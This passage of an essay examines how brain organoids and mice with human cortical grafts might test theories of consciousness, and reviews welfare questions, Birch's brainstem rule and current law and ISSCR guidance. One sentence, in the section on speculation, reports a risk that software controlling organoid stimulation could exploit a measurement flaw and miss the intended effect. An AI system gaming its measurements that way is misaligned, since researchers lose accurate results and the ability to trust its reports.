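Some theories treat part of a neuron's own structure as architecture rather than substrate. Lavazza discusses Jaan Aru's dendritic integration theory, which concerns large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex. These neurons receive one stream of signals near the top and another near the base, and a section in between lets the two interact. Under anaesthesia, the top seems to lose its influence on the base, which may be what removes consciousness. If this theory is right, a neuron's shape is part of the relevant architecture, and the longer branches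 that human neurons grow in rats could change the mechanism the theory describes.

Researchers can at least measure how growing in a dish affects cells. ISTA's *Brain and Organoid Side-by-Side* (2026) presents a mouse cortical organoid from Simon Hippenmeyer's group. According to the European Research Council's *Lacking 'sense of time'*, the group compared specific stages of the organoid with the mouse brain. Because both come from the same species, any difference is more likely to come from the growth conditions.

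A reversible change in a single piece of tissue avoids most of the problem. Researchers can make neurons sensitive to light, silence some of their fibres for a few seconds and then let them recover. The cells keep the same age, type and blood supply, and the researchers can repeat the comparison many times. However, this only works for connections that already exist, so it cannot test the effect of a layered cortex in tissue that never formed one.

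### The lack of an independent sign

Suppose researchers did manage to change only the architecture. They would still have to find out whether the change affected experience.

*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* uses fish to illustrate the difficulty. If consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, fish cannot feel pain, because they have no cortex, but if local feedback is enough, perhaps they can. Knowing whether fish feel pain would help decide between these theories, but nobody can observe a fish's pain directly.

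A test for consciousness would help only once someone had validated it. Bayne, Seth and colleagues note in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that we can't work out how often a test is right without knowing which of its subjects are conscious, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the test. We could use a theory to validate the test, but scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and each needs evidence about which systems are conscious. If that evidence comes from the same test, we risk reasoning in a circle.

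Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, distinguish two ways an inference from people to other systems can fail. Suppose an organoid responds to a pulse in a complex way, and someone argues that consciousness is the best explanation. It might be the best explanation in a person, but the argument assumes that it also applies to organoids, which is the point in dispute. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

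Someone might instead argue by analogy, from the resemblance between an organoid's bursts of activity and a premature baby's. This avoids assuming the conclusion, but it requires a reason to think the many differences between organoids and babies are irrelevant. Negro and Mudrik recommend combining the two kinds of argument so that each makes up for the other's weakness. They consider this the best method available but don't think it can settle the question yet.

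### Agreement between several markers

Bayne and colleagues hope that tests for consciousness will improve as thermometers did. People relied on their sense of hot and cold to build the first thermometers, which eventually became good enough to correct that sense. Researchers might likewise check tests for consciousness against one another, since different kinds of test are less likely to make the same mistakes.

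Few existing tests of consciousness suit neural tissue. Of the seven examples that Bayne and colleagues describe, six require the subject to receive sensory stimuli, follow instructions or use language. Only the perturbational complexity index (PCI) can be used on an organoid without senses, so there is no second test result to compare with it.

Neuron-on-chip systems are less like a brain than organoids are, but software can send them patterns. This advantage might let researchers adapt the tests for open-ended learning or for noticing a break in a sequence of tones.

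Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence if they measure the same thing. If two independent results are each three times as likely from conscious tissue as from non-conscious tissue, the pair is nine times as likely. But if both tests mainly measure complexity, the second result adds little and the combined factor stays close to three.

Several markers might also give matching results because they track something other than consciousness. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, ask whether PCI tracks experience or only states such as wakefulness and coma, which might occur with or without experience. Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects to a related proposal, arguing that inference to the best explanation cannot be neutral between theories.

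The method is probably not neutral, but it can still be useful. It only needs starting cases that supporters of rival theories agree on, such as people who are wide awake or under deep anaesthesia.

### Moving outward from people

Bayne and colleagues, like Lavazza, would extend tests step by step from people to organoids. They add that a surprising result at any step could change how much researchers trust the test in people.

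It is difficult to decide which populations are most similar. An organoid grown from human cells is genetically closer to us than a bee is, but a bee can fly and learn. Brown and colleagues want to include a wide range of animals from the start, because researchers can give them many different tests. These include tests for particular kinds of learning and for signs of planning, dreamlike sleep, or decisions in which an animal weighs feelings against other information.

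If they are right, transplants are a better next step than organoids in a dish, because taking a test straight from hospital patients to organoids changes almost everything at once. Control, apallial and xenocortical mice all have a brainstem, a body and much the same everyday behaviour, so a test that works in the controls has a reasonable chance of working in the other two groups.

### Testing a mechanism instead of an experience

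Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing what a theory predicts about neurons. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that some parts of integrated information theory (IIT) are easier to test than others. Some writers therefore distinguish a "weak" IIT, about measurable correlates of integrated information, from a "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with a certain causal structure. Experiments on tissue could provide evidence about how wiring affects integration, but not about whether integration is experience.

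GNWT offers a clearer example. It holds that ignition is all-or-nothing, so a weak signal stays local while a slightly stronger one suddenly spreads through the network. Researchers could give an assembloid gradually stronger pulses and look for a sudden jump in the response. They could then silence the fibres between its parts. If distant parts still ignited together, that would count against the theory's account of how ignition spreads.

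Before anyone ran this experiment, the theory's supporters would have to say how ignition differs from an ordinary burst, because two-month-old organoids already switch suddenly from silence to firing across the whole network. They might answer that ignition broadcasts particular information, so researchers should be able to look at activity in distant parts of the tissue and tell which pulse caused it. A definition like this would make the theory easier to test, even if the experiment didn't show whether the tissue was conscious.

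Lavazza sees a similar opportunity to test dendritic integration theory. Separating the two ends of a neuron is extremely difficult in animals and currently impossible in human volunteers, but it might be possible in organoids. The short branches of neurons grown in a dish could be an obstacle.

Findings from tissue can also suggest experiments on people. In Colombi's regrown cultures, carbachol raised the complexity of spontaneous activity much more than it raised the perturbational index. Researchers could look for a drug that changes one of these measures much more than the other in volunteers, then check which measure better matches what the volunteers report. The evidence about consciousness would still come from the volunteers.

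### How much a negative result shows

Lavazza hopes that consistently negative results could rule out consciousness in an organoid. Whether they could depends on how often the test would miss consciousness that was present. Bayne and colleagues warn that a test with low or unknown sensitivity cannot justify claims that consciousness is absent.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pieces of neural tissue are conscious. Suppose also that a weak test detects 20 per cent of the conscious pieces and wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of the others.

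| | Conscious | Not conscious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Negative result | 80 | 855 | 935 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Before the test, the chance that a given piece is conscious is 10 per cent. After a negative result it is 80 out of 935, or 8.6 per cent. A positive result would raise it to 20 out of 65, or 31 per cent. In terms of odds, the calculation for a negative result is:

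odds after = odds before × (chance of a negative result if conscious ÷ chance of a negative result if not conscious)

The odds before the test are 1 to 9. The fraction in brackets is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, which is close to 1, so a negative result barely changes the odds. If the test detected 95 per cent of conscious tissue, only 5 of 860 negative results would come from conscious pieces, and the chance that a piece with a negative result is conscious would fall to 0.6 per cent.

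Repeating the weak test helps only if its errors are independent. Ten independent negative results would lower the chance to about 2 per cent. But if the test misses consciousness because the electrodes touch only one side of the organoid, it will miss it every time, and the last nine results add no information.

Nobody knows what numbers to put in the table for real tissue. Koch explains that probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the cases given a 10 per cent chance of being conscious turn out to be so. He argues that nobody can check this for AI, and it is no easier to check for organoids. A sceptic could say that the test detects only 5 per cent of conscious organoids, the same as its false alarm rate, in which case a negative result should not change anyone's mind.

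### An experiment on mice without a cortex

Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, points out that cortex-centred and brainstem-centred theorists agree that a person without a working brainstem feels nothing, but disagree about why. On a cortex-centred view, experience needs the brainstem but is not produced by it, just as a computer program needs a power cable but is not run by it. On a brainstem-centred view, the top of the brainstem helps to produce experience.

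Destroying the brainstem cannot separate these views, because both predict that consciousness will disappear. Removing the cortex can, and apallial mice have almost none.

The experiment also needs a behaviour that changes with awareness. Brown and colleagues suggest combining animal tests with methods that separate conscious from unconscious responses, and they cite a 2021 experiment that did this with rhesus monkeys. A version for mice could work as follows:

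1. Human volunteers see a brief flash on one side of a screen, and a target then appears on the other side. Some flashes are clear and others are barely visible. If the volunteers see a flash, they should use the rule and look to the opposite side. If they do not see it, it should draw their attention to the wrong side. If reported awareness does not make this difference, the researchers abandon the task.
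2. Ordinary mice learn the same rule to get water. They should move away from clear flashes but towards faint ones.
3. Apallial and xenocortical mice do the same task. A light-sensitive protein lets the researchers silence the human neurons on a random half of the trials. Some xenocortical mice receive the light but lack the protein, as a control.
4. All the mice also do an easier task, in which the flash stays on until they choose. This requires the same rule and the same self-control, but the mouse does not have to catch a brief flash.

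The important result is that a mouse moves away from clear flashes but towards faint ones. A mouse that could not see the flashes at all would choose at random.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Apallial mice reverse as ordinary mice do | Evidence against cortex-centred theories, because a response that depends on awareness in people can occur with almost no cortex |
| Only xenocortical mice reverse, and they stop when the graft is silent | Evidence for cortex-centred theories, and a sign that the graft does some of the work of the missing cortex |
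| Only xenocortical mice reverse, and silencing the graft makes no difference | The graft probably helped the rest of the brain to develop, which weakly favours brainstem-centred theories |
| Neither group reverses, but both manage the easier task | Weak evidence for cortex-centred theories |
| Neither group manages the easier task | No evidence either way |

A reversal in apallial mice would be the most informative result. A cortex-centred theorist could reply that the mice produced the reversal unconsciously, but would have to explain why the same pattern goes with awareness in people. The researchers would also need to check that the result did not depend on how much cortex each mouse had left.

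The second result would leave brainstem-centred theorists a better reply, because they could say that the graft helps a mouse process brief flashes but that the mouse was conscious without it. If both groups failed, the result would show the least, as with any weak test. Birch similarly warns that organoids attached to muscles might show no signs of sentience only because they cannot control their movements well.

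Most of the methods already exist. Apallial mice can walk and explore, and light-sensitive human grafts have worked in rats. *A neurorecording toolkit for longitudinal assessments of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Herrema, Kharitonova and colleagues) describes tools for recording from such grafts in live animals over long periods, which could help researchers follow the mice through training. The main uncertainty is whether apallial mice could learn the rule, given their memory problems.

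### From neurons to machines

If an experiment provided good evidence that a particular architecture of living neurons was conscious, it would show that the architecture is sufficient for consciousness in living tissue. Concluding that a silicon chip with the same architecture would also be conscious requires a further premise, that neurons contribute to consciousness only through the functions they perform. Computational functionalists accept this premise, but comparisons among living neurons cannot test it, because all the systems are made of the same kind of material. Even functionalists would have to show that the chip reproduced the right functions in enough detail. Koch mentions features of neurons that conventional digital hardware may not reproduce, including the way their branches combine continuous and discrete signals. A negative result would be easier to extend to machines. If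 an architecture produced no experience in healthy living neurons, functionalists should not expect it to produce any in silicon, and people who think that being alive matters to consciousness would have even less reason to. But with tests as weak as the present ones, researchers could hardly establish that the neurons had no experience.

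## Whether the systems could suffer and what protecting them would involve

Something can be conscious without being able to suffer. A piece of tissue might, for example, have a faint experience of light that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Evidence that an organoid was conscious would therefore not settle whether it could suffer. When human tissue is transplanted into an animal, the animal's welfare is also at stake, because it may suffer even if the tissue adds nothing to its experience. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) treats whether organoids could become sentient and whether host animals face new welfare risks as separate questions.

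### When tissue becomes a sentience candidate

Nobody knows what sentience requires, and rules that wait for an answer might come too late. Birch therefore looks for agreement on which answers are reasonable. He borrows the idea from political science, where people who disagree about the best policy may still agree about which options deserve a hearing. He thinks five positions on sentience do, starting with the most restrictive:

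1. Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It requires the neocortex (the layered cortex of mammals), so only mammals have it.
3. Mammals need a neocortex for it, but other animals can do the same job with other structures, as birds may.
4. Structures in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can produce it without a cortex, but only in vertebrates.
5. The midbrain can produce it, and so can structures that do a similar job in other animals, such as insects.

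Birch sets aside views outside this range for practical decisions. For instance, a theory that located sentience wherever there are the most neurons would place it in the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. But people born without a cerebellum can have otherwise normal cognitive development.

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. The system's sentience need not be probable, but in Birch's account anyone who puts a candidate at risk of suffering without considering proportionate precautions is being reckless or negligent. Birch admits that deciding what is irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement.

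Birch's most contentious exclusion is the strong form of integrated information theory (IIT), which he says would make even kidney organoids conscious to some degree. Supporters of IIT will not accept that their theory should be confined to academic discussion. But Birch also points out that they do not yet have a theory of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Someone who accepts IIT might therefore believe that an organoid is conscious without knowing what to protect it from, so the organoid would still fail the second condition.

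### The brainstem rule

Small size alone is a poor reason to think organoids cannot feel anything, though sceptics often cite it. Bees have about a million neurons, and Birch counts them as sentience candidates. In 2019 the Green Neuroscience Laboratory worried publicly that organoids might feel pain. Greely replied, in The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*, that scientists think this unlikely because even the largest organoids, with one or two million neurons, are not big or complex enough.

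Birch agrees that present organoids are not candidates, but he bases this on how they are organised. They have no working brainstem, and all five positions imply that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing. That is why doctors may remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead.

He therefore proposes a "brainstem rule". An organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops a working brainstem, or grows connections into one, and the brainstem regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. An artificial equivalent of a brainstem would also count. Meeting the rule is enough to call for precautions but does not show that the organoid is sentient. An organoid that fails the rule could still be a candidate on other grounds.

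Two experiments persuaded Birch that the rule could soon matter. In one, organoids spontaneously grew optic vesicles, the precursors of eyes. In the other, organoids placed next to a piece of mouse spinal cord with muscle attached grew fibres into the cord and made the muscle contract. Birch imagines somebody repeating this with a whole living mouse brainstem. We would then have reason to treat the result as a sentience candidate, to be consistent with how we treat people born with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of the cortex but have a working brainstem.

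The clause about artificial brainstems is the hardest to apply. A steady dose of an arousal chemical like carbachol would not give an organoid a sleep-wake cycle. But software can already deliver such chemicals to rented organoids, and doing so on a daily schedule might make the tissue alternate between sleep-like and wake-like activity. It is unclear whether that would count as regulating arousal or only imitating its most visible sign.

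The comparison with brain death is also limited because it shows what a human brain needs, and an organoid might work differently. According to Undark, Alysson Muotri is among the few researchers who believe organoids may already be conscious in "their own way". Birch answers that scepticism should be the default for tissue outside a living animal. Neuroscientists have worked with small samples of cortex for years without anyone suggesting the samples were sentient, so people who worry about an organoid should say what makes it different.

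### What an organoid's welfare could consist of

Browning and Veit (2023), in *The welfare of brain organoids*, ask what would be good or bad for an organoid if it became a candidate for consciousness. They use "sentience" for any subjective experience, so they treat the ability to feel good or bad as a separate question. They suggest three kinds of evidence for this ability: the tissue might contain pathways like those that produce pleasure and displeasure in a human brain, it might learn from reward and punishment, or it might have the neurotransmitters involved in such feelings, including dopamine and serotonin. Because these chemicals have many other functions, finding them would be only weak evidence, but pleasant or unpleasant experience would be unlikely without them.

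It is harder to say which feelings an organoid could have. Biologists can ask what an animal needs in the wild, and therefore what it would benefit from wanting or fearing, but an organoid has no natural way of life. Human life is not much of a guide either, because hunger depends on signals from the gut and hormones in the blood, and according to some theories, people learn most of their emotions from those around them. Browning and Veit would look first for a few basic states of the kind the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed, such as fear, rage and play.

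Most methods for measuring animal welfare rely on behaviour or on the state of the whole body. For organoids, Browning and Veit suggest watching for activity in pleasure-related pathways while changing the material the organoid grows on or the way researchers handle it. They also propose two longer-term measures from animal research, telomere length and the volume of the hippocampus. Telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, wear down faster in animals with more stressful lives. Neurons' telomeres don't seem to shorten, but those of the brain's supporting cells do. The hippocampus tends to be larger in animals with better experiences.

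Neither measure would transfer easily to organoids. Telomeres shorten whenever cells divide, so they would shorten in a fast-growing organoid whether or not it felt anything. Cells in organoids are also under metabolic stress, which might shorten telomeres too. Browning and Veit acknowledge that even in animals, nobody has fully validated telomere length as a measure of experience rather than physical stress. The hippocampal measure requires a hippocampus or something similar, which current organoids do not have.

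They also raise the possibility of limiting how long laboratories may keep organoids, perhaps to one year. Arlotta's group has already kept some for five years. An age limit would be easy to enforce, but an old cortical organoid with no arousal system seems less worrying than a young assembloid that has one. Browning and Veit expect a sentient organoid to have simple needs, so protecting it might not burden researchers much.

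### Pain signals and random pulses

Browning and Veit argue that an organoid is unlikely to feel pain when someone cuts it, because brain tissue has no nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect injury. Their argument does not apply to the pain-pathway assembloid, which contains sensory neurons of that kind.

Injury signals in the assembloid are weak evidence of pain, since an anaesthetised patient has them too. Tissue without injury signals might also feel pain, because pain pathways might become active without their usual input. Birch mentions phantom pain, which people feel in a missing limb, as a reason not to assume that such tissue is safe, as do Browning and Veit. Birch extends the worry to thirst, hunger and cold. If pain and injury signals can each occur without the other, then researchers would need to look for whatever the brain does to make a signal unpleasant, and nobody has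 found that in the assembloid.

DishBrain raises a different worry. Its neurons received random pulses for four seconds after each miss, or about four and a half minutes in total in a session with 69 misses. Over the session, their activity changed in a way that made misses less common. An animal that behaved like this would seem to be avoiding something unpleasant.

Browning and Veit count learning from punishment among their signs, but only in a system that is already a plausible candidate on other grounds, which a flat culture is not. A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that the pulses disrupted whichever connections had led to a miss, and this need not have been unpleasant.

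Behaviour that balanced one need against another would be a better sign of conscious feelings. Browning and Veit suggest that these feelings may help an animal weigh competing demands, such as finding food and avoiding pain. DishBrain had only one demand to meet. A culture that gave up part of a reward to avoid a particular kind of pulse would be stronger evidence, although a programmer could write software that did the same.

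| Possible sign of good or bad feelings | Pain-pathway assembloid | DishBrain | Xenocortical mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable brain structures | Part of the route for pain signals | None known | The mouse's own deep structures |
| Learning from reward and punishment | Cannot affect its input | Yes, in a simple form | Poor at trace conditioning |
| Dopamine and serotonin | No known source | No known source | The mouse's own brainstem |

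### The welfare of host animals

Of the systems in the table, the xenocortical mouse has the strongest claim to protection, mostly for reasons unrelated to its human cells. Birch wrote in 2024, before the apallial mice, that animals with human grafts are clearly sentient because the host animals are. A cortex-centred theorist might not extend this to an animal with so little cortex. But the mouse has a working brainstem in a living body, so anyone who accepts the brainstem rule for organoids would seem to have to accept that the mouse is a sentience candidate too.

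Lavazza argues that sentience in these mice may change as the graft matures, so we should not treat it as a fixed property of their species. The mice might come to suffer more, continue to suffer but lose the usual ways of showing it, or develop unfamiliar experiences whose effect on their welfare is hard to interpret. In each case, laboratories could underestimate the harm if they rely on the signs they normally use, such as withdrawal from heat.

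Lavazza therefore wants repeated welfare assessments and more cautious criteria for stopping as the graft matures. He reports similar proposals from Farahany and Seth, under which researchers would schedule monitoring in advance and oversight committees could require changes to the study, pause it or stop it if familiar behaviour became a less reliable guide to distress.

A schedule set in advance is useful because it makes researchers check even when nothing seems wrong. It is less clear how a committee would know that a familiar sign had become unreliable. Researchers could give the mice a drug for pain or anxiety and see whether their behaviour became more normal. If a mouse kept avoiding the centre of the chamber after an effective dose, poor coordination would become a more likely explanation, though not the only one.

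Lavazza also wants reviewers to count the harm of making an apallial mouse. Kaganovsky and colleagues gave the animals extra food, weaned them late and used anaesthesia and pain relief. But they also killed most of the littermates that had an intact cortex, so that the others would face less competition for resources. Those deaths are among the experiment's harms, whatever one thinks about the human tissue. The researchers also used organoids to create a new kind of research animal, although supporters of organoids often present them as a replacement for animal research.

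Some ethicists see less need for special attention. *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* describes a 2022 position paper in which Insoo Hyun and colleagues said that neuroscientists and regulators should follow existing animal welfare standards rather than worry about human-like consciousness. They argued that grafts lack the size, cell types and architecture for higher-order thinking. *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* warns that wanting to avoid sensationalism can lead people to underestimate real problems, and notes that a paper showing working connections between human grafts and their hosts had appeared six days before the position paper. Hyun and colleagues are probably right about higher-order thinking, but a mouse can suffer without it. Lavazza accepts that the existing principles apply, but argues that reviewers can't apply them once at the start and assume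 that the answer still holds six months later.

The xenocortical team decided to stop before a possible hallmark of consciousness could form. Farahany told NPR that this decision raises questions, such as whether an animal on its way to becoming conscious has different interests or rights. The cut-off protects against experience that the graft might add, but on a brainstem-centred view the mouse was conscious all along. Stopping early shortens any suffering but does not address whether the mouse was suffering before then.

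### A moratorium or case-by-case review

If researchers create an organoid that is a sentience candidate, Birch suggests that governments could ban that type of organoid, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. He argues that this would not be drastic, because researchers could still study kidney organoids, gut organoids and simpler brain organoids. He compares it to the limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which is 14 days in the UK. Society has chosen to keep that limit even though research on older embryos would teach us a lot.

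Alternatively, governments could allow the research under a licence, as they do with animals. Scientists would have to show that they needed a sentience candidate rather than a simpler organoid, and a review board would weigh the likely harms against the benefits. Birch argues that laboratories already experiment on mice, which are clearly sentient, so it would be inconsistent to ban research on an organoid that might be sentient if the alternative was to use more mice.

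Weighing the harms would be difficult because the result depends on how likely organoids are to be able to suffer. Suppose a study could use either 50 mice or 1,000 organoids. If there is a 1 per cent chance that organoids of this type can suffer as much as a mouse, the expected number of sufferers is 10 with the organoids and 50 with the mice, so the organoids look better. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected number with the organoids is 100 and the mice look better, but nobody can say with any confidence which of the two probabilities is right.

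The organoids are all of the same type, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can. If the chance that they can suffer is 1 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that using them harms nobody and a 1 per cent chance that it harms 1,000 subjects at once, a fact the average does not show. Birch asks review boards to weigh the risks in broad terms and does not expect them to make such calculations. He also asks them to debate whether known harm to mice is really easier to justify than speculative harm to tissue.

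He leaves the choice open and suggests that different organoids might call for different responses. Review is easier to defend than a ban when an organoid would replace an animal. The consistency argument gives less support to creating a sentience candidate that would not replace an animal, and a targeted ban is easier to defend in those cases.

### The objection that this is speculation

In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) think ethicists already spend too much time on organoid consciousness. They sort the risks of combining organoids with AI by the evidence for them. Researchers have already observed contaminated cell lines, large differences between batches and biased medical algorithms. A plausible risk that has not yet been observed is that software controlling an organoid's stimulation could learn to exploit a flaw in the measurements instead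 of producing the intended effect. They put consciousness in the weakest category, which covers possibilities with no evidence for or against them.

Harris and colleagues also point to tissue that surgeons remove from human and animal brains. This tissue can be much larger than an organoid, with mature structure and cells, and it may have helped store memories. Yet people generally regard it as non-conscious and give it no moral status, so Harris and colleagues conclude that worrying about present organoids is premature at best. They fear that early legislation would lead to unjustified moratoriums and delay useful technology. They would rather see stronger protection for animals that are clearly sentient.

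*Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* found that 61 per cent of the news articles in its sample discussed artificial consciousness, while only two articles, or 2 per cent, discussed animal experimentation. This balance is strange because the animals that host transplanted organoids are the subjects most likely to suffer.

The comparison with surgical tissue is also a good reason not to be alarmed about cortical organoids, and Birch makes a similar comparison. But it doesn't apply to an organoid with a brainstem, because surgically removed cortex has none. Harris and colleagues find the usual arguments against organoid consciousness too simplistic, and they accept that action would be needed if several indicators of morally relevant capacities appeared together. They want speculative ethics to identify early warning signs, and the brainstem rule is a fairly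 good example of one. It would also restrict very little research at present, since it applies to hardly any existing organoids. The objection is stronger against broad rules that would burden every laboratory growing neural tissue.

A moratorium would also have drawbacks. Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* quotes a podcast in which Farahany calls the research "our best hope" of relieving the enormous suffering that neurological and psychiatric disorders cause. People with those disorders certainly suffer, and present organoids probably do not. This is a powerful argument against a general halt, but not against protections, and Farahany thinks proper guidelines could address organoid welfare without giving up the research. The argument also applies mainly to medical research. An experiment that tests a theory of consciousness might one day help patients who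 can't communicate, but it is further from relieving anyone's suffering.

### Why a better test needs more protection

In the interview *The ethics of human brain surrogates research*, Greely explains why researchers build substitutes for the human brain. The best way to study it would be to experiment on a living one, but ethics committees will not let anyone cut up a living person's brain. Birch writes in The Wall Street Journal's *When the Brain Cells in the Petri Dish Stare Back* that as experiments get closer to a real brain, they also get closer to creating sentient beings. Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues had raised the same problem in *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue* (2018).

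Medical researchers can often avoid making tissue that might be conscious. Someone who studies how neurons migrate needs tissue that resembles a brain in that respect and can leave out everything else. But researchers who want to test theories of consciousness need tissue that resembles a brain in the respects that might make it conscious.

The conflict between testing theories of consciousness and avoiding the risk of suffering almost follows from the logic of testing. A system can help decide between two theories only if they disagree about whether it is conscious, so one of them must imply that it is. If that theory is reasonable, there is a realistic possibility that the system is conscious. If the theory also implies that the system can feel good or bad, the feature that makes the system a good test also makes it meet the first of Birch's conditions. For example, giving a cortical organoid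 a brainstem would be an excellent way to study what the brainstem contributes, but it would also trigger Birch's rule about brainstems.

If researchers had a perfect test for consciousness, the information they could expect from it, in bits, would depend on how likely they already thought it was that the tissue was conscious.

| Chance that the tissue is conscious | Expected information from a perfect test |
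|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |

A test for consciousness is most informative when a system is as likely to be conscious as not, but at that point the risk of harming a conscious subject is already serious. As consciousness becomes more likely, the risk grows and researchers learn less from the test. Real tests are far from perfect, so researchers could create a system with an even chance of being conscious and learn almost nothing from it. This is a strong reason to improve the tests by trying them on people, who can consent and describe their experiences, before building tissue that needs testing.

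Researchers could also try to build tissue that might be conscious but is unlikely to suffer, by leaving out anything that resembles a pain pathway or a source of dopamine. This might work for testing a theory about vision, but not for testing brainstem-centred theories like Panksepp's, because they hold that the most basic experiences are feelings, and tissue without feelings would not test that.

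Using apallial mice avoids part of the problem, because animal research already has a system of review and nobody has to create a new kind of possible subject in a dish. But an experiment in which the mice work for water would require keeping them thirsty, and letting the grafts mature would require keeping them alive longer than the first study did.

The conflict may ease if the research succeeds. Ankeny and Wolvetang argue that good science and good ethics depend on understanding consciousness in organoids and what makes a good model of the brain. If researchers learned which arrangements of neurons can't suffer, they could work on those freely and keep the strictest protections for the rest. But learning this might first require experiments on some arrangements that can suffer.

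## Ethics guidance and rules now in force

Researchers running such experiments face many rules about the people who donate cells and the animals that receive grafts, but hardly any about the neural tissue itself. Some of these rules are laws, which bind everyone in a country. Others are professional guidance, which is not legally binding, although a laboratory that ignores it may lose funding or struggle to publish. Nobody has to follow the proposals that several groups have made since late 2025.

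*Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report by the UK's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, is a good guide to the law. The council's working group looked at the UK, the United States, Germany and China, and found guidance specifically about neural organoids only in China.

### What the law covers

Two UK laws cover the embryos and donated tissue from which brain organoids can be made, but not the organoids themselves. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 governs research on embryos, but it stops applying once scientists have turned an embryo into a line of stem cells. The Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent from people who donate tissue, but it excludes material created outside the body, including reprogrammed stem cells and the organoids grown from them. Parliament passed the 2004 Act after scandals over hospitals that had kept patients' organs, and it had no reason then to consider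 brain organoids.

Oversight can depend more on the source of the cells than on what the tissue can do. The UK Stem Cell Bank's steering committee reviews projects that use embryonic stem cells, under a voluntary code. Scientists who start from reprogrammed skin cells do not need its approval, even if they grow the same kind of organoid.

US federal law restricts funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, but largely does not cover organoids made from reprogrammed cells. Germany allows research on embryonic stem cell lines only if they date from before May 2007. Its national academy of sciences considers existing rules adequate for organoids in a dish, but recommends specialised ethics review for transplanting organoids into animal brains.

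Animals have much stronger legal protection than brain organoids. In Great Britain, the Home Office must license the researcher, the institution and the project before anyone can experiment on a living vertebrate, and an ethics body at the institution reviews the project first. These rules cover a mouse because it is a living vertebrate, whichever theory of consciousness is right, but they do not cover a human organoid in a dish, however complex it becomes.

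China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued guidelines for research on human organoids in April 2025. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, they call for ethics committees with relevant expertise and limits on mixing human and animal cells in transplants. Under the guidelines, donors should have the chance to consent again if the research changes unexpectedly, and laboratories should monitor neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness, using electrical recordings and other biological markers.

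The guidelines are hard to apply because they have no numerical thresholds. The requirement to look for consciousness is also hard to meet, because nobody has validated a test for it in organoids. A laboratory could record activity for months without knowing which result should make it stop.

### The stem cell society's guidelines

The most influential professional guidance comes from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which has nearly 5,000 members in more than 80 countries. Funders require or encourage compliance with its guidelines, and journals check that papers comply, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's report on a November 2025 conference of scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar, California. The society itself can't fine anyone or close a laboratory.

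The ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), the current text on laboratory research, sorts research into five categories. Specialised review is done by scientists, ethicists, legal experts and community members who take no part in the research.

| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | No specialised review | Organoids in a dish, or human cells transplanted into an animal after birth |
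| 1B | A report to the specialised committee, but usually no further review | Human stem cells in an animal embryo that stays in a dish |
| 2 | Approval and monitoring by the specialised committee | Human stem cells in an animal embryo that develops in a womb |
| 3A | Not allowed for now | Pregnancy with a genetically edited human embryo |
| 3B | Prohibited | Breeding together animals whose human cells could form eggs or sperm |

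The ISSCR does not require laboratories to report work on organoids in a dish, because that work is in Category 1A and the reporting requirement applies to Category 1B. The conference report incorrectly states that reporting is required.

The society justifies the exemption by saying that there is currently no biological evidence of concerns such as consciousness or pain in organoids that correspond to the central nervous system. It adds that researchers should be aware of ethical issues that may arise as they let organoids mature for longer or combine several of them.

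Arlotta's group has already kept organoids for five years, and Pașca's group has joined four organoids into a pain pathway. Neither advance moves the tissue into a stricter category, because the ISSCR guidelines do not specify how old or complex an organoid must be before it needs specialised review. Even Lavazza's consciousnessoids, which researchers would build to test whether they could be conscious, would seem to be exempt. The ISSCR encourages researchers to ask their committee which category applies, but those who feel sure may not ask.

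The ISSCR is much stricter about early embryo models grown from stem cells than about brain organoids. Researchers must explain why a simpler model would not work, propose a time limit based on developmental milestones, and report regularly during the experiment. The ISSCR considers an open-ended time limit "never appropriate". It could set similar requirements for laboratories that grow the most complex brain organoids.

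### Extra review for transplants

Transplants of human neural cells into animals after birth are also in Category 1A, but the ISSCR requires the institution's animal research committee to review them with help from people who know stem cell or developmental biology. Researchers should first establish what is normal for the animals, then run small pilot studies and keep recording any deviations. While the experiment is under way, the committee should be able to change it or withdraw animals.

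This is close to what Lavazza wants for xenocortical mice. But the ISSCR's list starts from behaviour typical of the species, so it works less well if the graft changes what a familiar behaviour means.

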